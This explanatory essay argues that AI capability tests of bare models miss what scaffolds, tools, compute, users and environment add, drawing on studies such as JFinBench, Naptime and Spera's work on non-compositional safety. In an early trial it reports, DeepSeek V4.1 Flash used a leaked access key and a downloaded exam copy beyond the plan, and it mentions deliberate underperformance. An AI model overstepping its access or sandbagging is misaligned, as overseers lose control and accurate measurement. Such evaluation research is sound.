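# Why testing model components can miss capabilities that emerge from how they are used

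## What does a test of a model on its own leave out?

Developers, customers and governments judge artificial intelligence (AI) models largely by benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. The tester runs every model with the same instructions, tools and computing budget, but later users need not keep to these conditions. They may connect the model to better tools, let it work for longer, combine it with other models or learn over months how to get more out of it, and the resulting system may then complete tasks that the model failed in the test. Most benchmarks are *component tests*, which test one part of a system, usually a model, while keeping everything around it fixed and often simple. Military analysts face a similar problem, because what weapons achieve depends on *force employment*, the doctrine, tactics and skill with which an army uses them.

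A question in *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) gives a small example. The study gave 12 language models questions from Japanese finance certification exams, at first without tools. For this question, the models had to pick the two correct statements out of four about company accounting rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed in all three runs, twice choosing the same wrong pair and once giving no answer. It was using the rules from before a March 2026 amendment. The researchers then gave the same model, without retraining it, a command line, internet access and up to six hours. Its first requests to the government's statute database came back empty, so it inspected the replies and found that the database had moved. It requested the law in force on the exam's reference date, decoded the files, and found that the amendment had merged one set of rules into another. It gave the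 right answer after 17 turns and 39 minutes, and was right in all three runs with tools.

Tools raised every model's score across the whole exam set, counting each model's best result among the setups tried. The gains ranged from 0.6 points for Claude Fable 5, which had little room to improve, to 29.9 points for GLM 5.3 Flash.

### The parts of a working system

The *model* is the trained network itself, which takes in text or images and produces text. Evaluators still have to decide what counts as one model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts the same network at two reasoning-effort settings as two models.

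The *scaffold*, which many authors call a harness, is the program around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model and a scaffold together make an *agent*. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides the scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what text the model has in front of it, running the loop of steps, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking and governing what happens. In the accounting example, the model wrote commands and the scaffold ran them and returned the output, so the model never accessed the internet directly.

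A *tool* is anything a model can use to act or look things up, such as a code interpreter, a debugger or a web browser. *Test-time compute* is the computing a model does while working on a task, often measured in tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The benefit of extra compute depends partly on having a *verifier*, a reliable way to check whether an attempted solution is correct.

Testing a model on its own also leaves out its users, whose importance is shown by two medical trials described in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. A later trial used the same cases and scoring, but had the doctor and the model each make an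 assessment before the model wrote a synthesis of the two. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

The last thing such a test leaves out is the environment, meaning whatever the agent finds where it works. In early trials that they excluded from their results, Sugiura and colleagues accidentally left an access key for other AI models in the workspace and omitted an image that one question depended on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash downloaded a copy of the exam and used the key to have two of Google's Gemini models transcribe the missing diagrams from it. The test therefore involved three models, although the researchers had planned to examine only one.

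*Effective capability* is what a model can get done given all of this. One can write it as a function:

effective capability = *f*(model, scaffold, tools, test-time compute, users, environment)

For a given task, *f* is the chance that the task gets done. A benchmark compares models, the first argument of *f*, while keeping every other argument fixed at one setting.

Adding to the arrangement does not always raise *f*. Kimi K2.6 scored 59.1 on the finance exams with no tools and 74.7 with a simple general-purpose scaffold, but 43.9 with its developer's own scaffold. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that GLM-5.1 did at least as well without tools as with them on unsolved biomedical research questions. This was true even on the criterion that rewards citing real evidence, where it scored 19.3 without tools and 17.1 with them.

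An evaluator also cannot measure each factor's effect separately and add up the results, because factors can have an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four scaffolds with several models on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with the model and with the benchmark.

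### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the scoring is valid, one success shows that a model can do a task with the scaffold, tools and budget it was given. A failure shows only that the model did not do the task in that setup. To conclude that the model cannot do the task, an evaluator would have to rule out every other setup, and no test covers them all.

The condition about valid scoring matters because an agent can get the right answer without the model working it out. Sugiura and colleagues gave zero to 8 of 11,556 attempts with one scaffold because a search result had shown the agent the published answer. In a more extreme and deliberate case, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, announces a scaffold that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. The scaffold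 completes the games but gives no evidence of any model's ability. Luck is a lesser worry, and repeating the runs deals with most of it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only when at least two independent runs solve it.

### Three reasons for a low score

Sometimes a model has an ability that the test does not draw out. *Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools, training and budget under which a model performs best, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between a measured score and what the same model achieves when better used. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the ARC games once the scaffold kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next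 and compacted long histories. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used the same two features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the lower-scoring one $26,000, so a bigger budget cannot explain the improvement.

People differ in their skill at elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious users vary in technical ability, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. The same model is therefore more dangerous when used by some people than by others, and a tester with little time for elicitation may measure what an unskilled user would get.

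A model can also score low because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, also at the institute, gave six models far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, increasing the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million raised scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points, so a low score at the usual limit is weak evidence of inability. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, the usual limit was already about 16 million tokens. Increasing it to 30 million added 0.3 points, so more tokens spent in the same way would hardly have helped.

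Some capabilities exist only when a model is combined with other components. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-6 Astra that could control a robot directly or hand work to a policy, a program trained to control the robot's movements. With each of two policies, the combination succeeded more often than either the agent or the policy alone. It raised the success rate by 11.6 points over the weaker policy and 6.8 points over the stronger one. On high-precision tasks, however, both combinations did worse than the policies alone. The accounting question is a clearer example. The model was recalling superseded rules, so better prompts or longer thinking could at most have produced a lucky guess, while the statute database contained the amendment but couldn't answer the question on its own.

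These categories overlap. For example, the standard ARC scaffold discarded the model's reasoning, which could also be described as a lack of memory, a missing resource. The distinction is still useful because each category needs a different remedy. The first needs better prompts and settings, the second a larger budget, and the third a test of the combination itself, because work on the bare model won't reveal the capability. All three differ from deliberate underperformance, in which a model could do the task in the setup tested but holds back.

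### What should evaluators test?

Some researchers conclude that tests should evaluate the whole system rather than the model alone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that isolating the core model will become impractical because developers often do not disclose how their systems work. They argue that it will also become uninformative because the result would not represent the system as people use it. They admit that testing whole systems has awkward consequences. A model would count as more intelligent whenever somebody wrote a better scaffold for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events would also become a test of web search once the system could go online.

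Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further, arguing that on long tasks the scaffold accounts for more of the variation in performance than the choice of model. That is probably too strong as a general rule. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimated separate effects for scaffolds and models from results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 percentage points and the model effects a somewhat larger 47.9, but the estimate rests on only 20 pairings of scaffold and model, and the effort of the competing teams also varied.

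Others prefer to test the model with a plain scaffold, some because they find that elaborate scaffolds change little. The evaluation group METR, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), compared its own simple scaffolds with the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, about what chance would produce, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. METR adds that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas its tests ran with no human involved, so the comparison leaves out whatever a user contributes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found that pass rates differed by no more than 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty. Under a tight budget, a difference in token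 use that large would soon affect how many tasks were solved.

The evidence is mixed on whether these effects fade as models improve. In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026), special code-search tools raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.114 to 0.214, but that of a 32-billion-parameter model only from 0.289 to 0.314. However, the study's check for memorised test material flagged several of its models, and all the models it tested are small by current standards. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which used a benchmark of general assistant tasks, found no such fading among Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Opus was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold on the benchmark's second level, where it scored 56% with its worst scaffold and 84% with its best.

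The ARC Prize Foundation prefers to test the bare model on principle, because a scaffold designed for particular games contains its designer's thinking about them, so the score partly measures the designer. In the foundation's early tests, one such scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicts that the best general ideas will move from scaffolds into the models that companies sell, as happened when step-by-step reasoning, at first a prompting technique, became part of OpenAI's o1. The foundation has since softened its position and now objects only to help designed for the test. After OpenAI's July result, François Chollet of ARC Prize accepted general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats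 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

Evaluators can also keep component scores and measure their limits. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether they are making a claim about a model or about a system. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that they ranked systems more reliably than models. On a scale where 1 means that no irrelevant variation disturbs the ranking, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by only about 0.10 at most, because a model that happens to suit the scaffold keeps its advantage however many tasks it attempts.

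On the Japanese exams, the ranking of the 12 models without tools correlated at 0.87 with their ranking with tools, and the same three models led both. An evaluator looking for the best model for Japanese finance would therefore lose little by testing without tools. But that test would mislead them about whether GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, is good enough for the work, because it trails the leader by 38 points without tools and by 10 with them.

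## How can a whole do what none of its parts can?

Neither Claude Fable 5 nor the statute database answered the accounting question alone, but together they did. Combinations can outperform their parts in at least four ways. A task may need two components at once. Error correction may make a long chain of fallible steps reliable, and repetition may make a rare success likely. Two changes that have little effect separately may have a large effect together. Each mechanism depends on conditions that real systems often don't meet.

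### Joint prerequisites

The simplest mechanism is conjunction, where a task needs both A and B but no single component has both. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally examines whether two agents are safe together if an evaluator has checked them separately and found that neither can reach some forbidden capability.

Engineers often draw a system's capabilities as a directed graph, with an arrow from *u* to *v* if having *u* is enough to make *v* available. Spera instead uses a directed hypergraph, which replaces the arrows with rules that can have several prerequisites. To find what a system can do, one starts with the capabilities it has, applies every rule whose prerequisites are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the *closure* of the starting set, written cl.

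The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and the forbidden *f*, and one rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. One agent might hold a password, for instance, and the other a connection to the network where it works. The closures are:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

Each agent passes its own check, but the pair reaches *f*.

No graph of single arrows can reproduce these three results. Neither *u*₁ nor *u*₂ alone leads to *f*, so the graph cannot contain a path to *f* from either node. Every path starts at a single node, so having both nodes adds no new path, and *f* remains unreachable. In such a graph, combining two safe sets of capabilities always produces a safe set. Anyone who approves a system because its components passed separately is relying on that property, which no longer holds once even one rule has two prerequisites.

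Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians studied rules of this form in the 1970s, and security researchers have long known that harmless privileges can combine into a harmful one. An engineer can also repair the graph by adding an artificial node that means "*u*₁ and *u*₂ together". Spera correctly replies that this node is not any component's capability, but the more practical problem is that the engineer must already know about the combination to add it.

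The theorem shows that safe parts can form an unsafe whole, but not how often they do. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two tool-use benchmarks and found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of them. An automated rule inferred the dependencies in one of the benchmarks, and Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which is the subject of a provisional patent. Still, the figure is plausible, because many ordinary tasks have joint prerequisites. In Spera's travel-agent example, the system starts with only two capabilities, reading the customer's request and looking up their profile. After five rounds of applying the rules, it has all twelve, including a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote.

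A computer can work out the closure quickly from a complete list of rules, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model. The rules also leave out two ways in which conjunction can fail. First, under the rules, success is automatic once the prerequisites are present. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that agents which get most individual tool calls right, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, frequently fail the whole task. Second, under the rules, adding a component never removes a capability, but Kimi K2.6 did worse on the finance exams with its developer's scaffold than with no tools.

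### Long chains

Many tests cover a single step of work that has dozens. If a task has 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose that the scaffold notices every failed step and repeats it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the chance of finishing becomes

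0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The retries add about one extra attempt over the whole task, and with them a system that usually fails nearly always succeeds, even though the model is no better.

The effect on task length is larger still. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to *s* as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy per step. At 95% per step, success falls below one half at step 14. With the retry, it does so at step 277. By the same formula, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% per step moves that point from step 69 to step 693, so a small gain on a short test can matter a lot in use.

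All this assumes that failures are independent, that the scaffold detects every failure, and that a failed attempt does no harm. Independence is doubtful because one error can lead to more. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for current models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and describes runs that tend either to go well or to fail completely.

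A retry may also be less likely to succeed than the first attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an older coding agent based on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. If retries in the 20-step example worked 57.2% of the time instead of 95%, the chance of finishing would be 65%.

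Detection makes a similar difference. A check that caught only half of the failures would bring the chance of finishing to 59%. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see what happened to errors. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The study shows that having the evidence in the record is not enough to prevent failure. However, it lacks a systematic human check of the annotations, and because it sampled only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

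The third assumption fails when steps affect the outside world. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, a retry may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another, giving each request a unique key, so the receiving system could ignore copies, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

On the other hand, an error may not ruin a task immediately, which leaves time to recover. In a model by Wang and colleagues, an error-free run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% survive.

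Where the conditions do hold, error correction can go very far. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked for one move at a time and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, the system requires a lead of *k* votes, and there are *s* steps, the chance of a perfect run is at least about

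[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the researchers measured, relying on single answers would give almost no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The actual run had no errors.

Voting worked because the model's errors rarely coincided. In two passes over 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. The researchers also discarded overlong and badly formatted answers because these tended to cluster on the same moves. However, they supplied the strategy in every prompt, and a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about executing a known plan, but provides little evidence about tasks where the hard part is finding one.

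### Repeated attempts

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will look incapable of it in most tests. If it can make *k* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, and a verifier recognises a correct one, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 100, this is 87%.

The formula applies to one problem, and applying it to a success rate averaged over many problems can be badly misleading. Suppose a model's average success rate is 2%. If every problem has that same rate, 100 attempts at each will solve 87% of them. If instead one problem in ten has a success rate of 20% and the model can never solve the rest, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each will solve only 10%.

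Real models fall between these extremes. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, explain that the unsolved share often shrinks in proportion to *k* raised to a power between 0 and −1. If the power is −0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. They prove that, with independent attempts and a fixed total budget, the best policy is to try every problem once, then keep repeating the process with only the unsolved ones.

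Models are also more consistent than their average success rate suggests, because some tasks are easier for them than others. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a benchmark of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs and passed 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. If every run of every task had a 61% chance of success, it would have passed only 2% of tasks all eight times.

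Without a verifier, most of the gain disappears. A hundred attempts at a 2% success rate produce about two correct answers, and picking one of the hundred at random gives a correct answer 2% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), only a small fraction of 10,000 samples were correct for many maths problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on 98.4% of its benchmark questions, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

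A weak verifier sets a limit that no number of attempts can overcome. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. For a model with a 2% success rate, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29,

so the system will be wrong 71% of the time however long it keeps trying. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where the usual verifiers are unit tests, short checks of whether code behaves as intended. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the standard tests but failed a more thorough set. Many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries. When the researchers assigned a cost to wrong code that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A proof checker does not have this weakness,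 because it accepts only valid proofs, so the mechanism is at its most powerful in formal mathematics.

Repetition also fails when every attempt fails for the same reason. A hundred more runs of Claude Fable 5 on the accounting question would probably have helped little if they had all relied on the same outdated rules. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. An error on the first set made an error on the second 3.0 to 10.7 times as likely, depending on the model. The study attributes this to stable false beliefs, although a mixture of easy and hard questions would also push the ratio above 1. Repetition looks more promising for coding agents. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in their results to differences between runs of the same model on the same problem, so another attempt often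 has a real chance of succeeding.

Different models also make overlapping errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if all the models in a pool fail on a share β of questions, no system that selects one of their answers can score above 1 − β. All 67 models in Chen's largest pool failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, so β was 5.2%, with a confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Estimating β from how often pairs of models fail together gave only 2.3%.

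Getting close to the ceiling without a verifier is also hard. On a mix of easier questions, Chen's best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%, but the best of four automatic selectors captured only 9% of the available gain. The ceiling does not apply to a system that builds a new answer out of pieces from several models, since that is a case of conjunction.

### Interaction

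Two changes to a system can each look useless and still transform it when made together. Suppose that there are two factors, each absent (0) or present (1). Let *y*₀₀ be the result with neither, *y*₁₀ and *y*₀₁ the results with one, and *y*₁₁ the result with both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

(*y*₁₁ − *y*₀₀) − (*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀) − (*y*₀₁ − *y*₀₀) = *y*₁₁ − *y*₁₀ − *y*₀₁ + *y*₀₀.

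If the effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. Here are invented success rates for a coding agent that may have a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and may have a short or a long computing budget:

| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 2% | 5% |
| Debugger | 4% | 70% |

With a short budget, the agent runs out of tokens before the debugger can help. With a long budget and no debugger, it uses the extra tokens to guess. An evaluator who starts with a short budget and no debugger, where the score is 2%, and changes one factor at a time will find gains of 2 and 3 points and predict 7% for the combination. The actual figure is 70%, so the interaction is 70 − 4 − 5 + 2 = 63 points.

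The effects look different when measured from the full system. Removing the debugger lowers performance by 65 points and cutting the budget lowers it by 66, although adding both raised it by only 68. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the success is due to the debugger.

Repeated attempts and a verifier interact in the same way. Suppose a system succeeds on 2% of attempts. Its success rate stays at 2% if it uses a verifier on a single attempt, or if it makes 100 attempts and picks an answer at random. With both 100 attempts and a verifier, the rate rises to 87%, an interaction of 85 points. Simulations of 73 Easting, a Gulf War tank battle, provide a real example of an interaction, between weapons and skill.

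Interactions can also be negative, usually because two changes solve the same problem. If either of two tools alone raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, adding their separate gains predicts 100% with both. If the actual rate with both is 75%, the interaction is −25 points. The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Success rates of 10% with neither factor, 30% with either one and 90% with both give an interaction of 40 points, but no interaction on a ratio scale, because each factor triples the rate whether or not the other is present. Percentage points are usually the better scale for deciding whether a system can do a dangerous or valuable task, because how often it succeeds is what matters.

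Measuring interactions takes more work than measuring separate effects. An interaction estimate combines four success rates, so it carries the random error of all four. With 100 runs in each cell, its standard error can be as large as 10 points, so an interaction of 63 points would be obvious but one of 10 could easily be chance. The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. Testing ten factors with two settings each takes 11 setups if the evaluator changes one factor at a time, and 1,024 if they test every combination.

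### In what sense do these capabilities emerge?

Researchers often call capabilities like these emergent. Spera's paper uses the word in a modest sense, for a capability that a system can reach, but not by using only rules with a single prerequisite. In the smallest example, the outcome is 1 if both prerequisites are present and 0 otherwise. No part has the capability on its own, but anyone who knows the rule can predict that the whole will have it.

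Some philosophers defend the much stronger claim that a whole can have properties nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of its parts and their arrangement. None of the four mechanisms supports this. For example, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of single moves and used them to choose the number of votes and estimate the cost. They then completed a million moves, as the theory predicted.

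Evaluators seldom know how the parts combine, and testing parts in pairs may not reveal this. Chen proves that two pools of models can match in every model's accuracy and in every pair's correlation, yet differ in how often all the models fail together. Suppose there are three models and four equally large groups of questions. In one pool, all three models fail the first group, and only one model, different each time, fails each of the other groups. In another pool, no model fails the first group, and a different pair fails each of the other groups. In both pools, every model fails half the questions and every pair fails together on a quarter. But a perfect selector, which picks a correct model whenever there is one, would score 75% with the first pool and 100% with the second. To tell the pools apart, an evaluator has to measure how often all three models fail the same question.

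## What do tools add to a bare model?

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), which tested whether language models could exploit flaws in software. They randomly generated small programs, each with a planted flaw and an input that would trigger it. Every test was therefore solvable, and because the programs were new, no model could have memorised the answers. The models did badly, and GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best at the time, scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites adjacent memory. Bhatt and colleagues expected models to improve with their general coding ability, but thought existing ones unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence.

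Later that year, Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same buffer overflow tests within a framework called Project Naptime, which provided tools, room to reason and several attempts. The model scored 1.00 without being retrained. On a second set of tests, where the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

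### What each tool replaced

In Meta's setup, the model received the full source code and had to reply with the input that would exploit the flaw. The required format left no space for reasoning, and the model could not run the program to test its answer. Security researchers instead make a guess, run the program, look at what happened and adjust. Naptime let the model do the same and write out its reasoning, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

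A Python interpreter did the exact calculations for the model. These tests can depend on an input of a precise length or a number in a precise binary form, and language models are unreliable at that kind of calculation. A debugger let the model pause the running program and inspect its memory, whose contents a model that only reads source code has to predict. The model could then use what it saw after a near miss to improve its next attempt.

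The code browser let the model look up individual functions and the places that use them, which helped compensate for its limited context. Glazunov and Brand call the browser excessive for such short programs, so it probably added little to these scores. The last tool, a reporter, let the model declare success, which a separate controller then verified.

The experiment doesn't test each part of this reasoning separately. Glazunov and Brand did not remove one tool at a time, so their results don't show how much the debugger contributed, or how much of the gain came from letting the model think for 16 steps. They did isolate one change in wording. Meta's buffer overflow prompt never mentioned that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. Adding a sentence that said so raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with the same tools and 20 attempts.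 This was a larger gain than the whole toolkit had produced for that model.

### The part played by repeated attempts

Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt, with one attempt and with 20, which makes it possible to separate the effect of repetition from that of the framework. These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
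|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The researchers expected the score with Meta's prompt to level off at around 0.50, however many guesses a model made. Every success with that prompt was partial, worth half a point, and a model could get one by happening to produce an input of about the right length.

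With the tools, repeated attempts helped some models a lot. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01 with one attempt and no Naptime, 0.02 with 20 attempts and no Naptime, 0.40 with Naptime and one attempt, and 0.99 with Naptime and 20 attempts. The combined gain of 0.98 is 0.58 more than the sum of the separate gains. This interaction is only 0.11 for GPT-4 Turbo, partly because its score could not go above 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows no interaction and gained almost nothing from the tools. To use Naptime, a model has to request the right code, write working Python, run the target and report the result, and weaker models could not reliably do all of that in one attempt.

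The improvement on the memory corruption tests is less impressive than the figures of 0.24 and 0.76 suggest. The 0.24 belonged to a different model, and GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Naptime also ran the programs with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors that might not cause a crash. That change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 with Meta's prompt. Then Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs had an unintended and much easier solution. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without it, given 20 attempts in each case.

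That last pair is the fairest comparison because both use the same model, tests, error detection and number of attempts. The gain of 0.23 is still large. But on a single attempt, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo only from 0.26 to 0.32, and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.27 to 0.22. Someone who tested only single attempts would have concluded that the tools hardly helped.

Some of the tests also remained unsolved. If GPT-4 Turbo had had the same 32% chance of solving each test, it would have solved nearly all of them within 20 attempts each. Raising the step limit helped in some cases. On the original tests, doubling it to 32 steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

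### The warning about real-world usefulness

Glazunov and Brand wrote that tools like theirs needed substantial progress before they would affect security researchers' daily work. The benchmark always contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas much of the work in real software lies in deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. They more or less agreed with Meta's practical conclusion but rejected the test that had led to it, because a test with no room for reasoning or feedback could miss a breakthrough.

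The first real result came within months, when Google Project Zero (2024), both researchers' team, reported that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, before the faulty code reached an official release. Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team also tried to find the flaw by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw before anyone could exploit it.

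### Measuring the gain in training compute

Naptime is a single case, in a field where exact calculation and feedback matter unusually much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already asked how large such gains are in general. They surveyed what they call post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and sorted them into five kinds:

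- *Tool* enhancements teach a model to use something like a web browser or a calculator.
- *Prompting* enhancements change the text it receives, for instance by adding solved examples or asking it to reason step by step.
- *Scaffolding* enhancements organise its reasoning, or the flow of information between copies of it.
- *Solution choice* enhancements produce several candidate answers and select one.
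- *Data* enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

Naptime combines at least the first four kinds of change, if one counts its room for reasoning as prompting.

Different techniques improve different benchmarks, and five points on one test may be worth far more than five on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every improvement into the amount of extra training that would have produced it. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is then

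*C*′ / *C*.

One of their conversions concerns a verifier for maths problems. The original verifier learned from whether final answers were right, and an improved version learned from human judgements of each step. The improved version raised the score by about 8 percentage points. To convert this, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model with the original kind of verifier. It had about 200 times the training compute and scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller one, so multiplying compute by 200 was worth 20 points. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, 8 points are worth

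200^(8/20) ≈ 8.3,

or roughly eight times the training compute.

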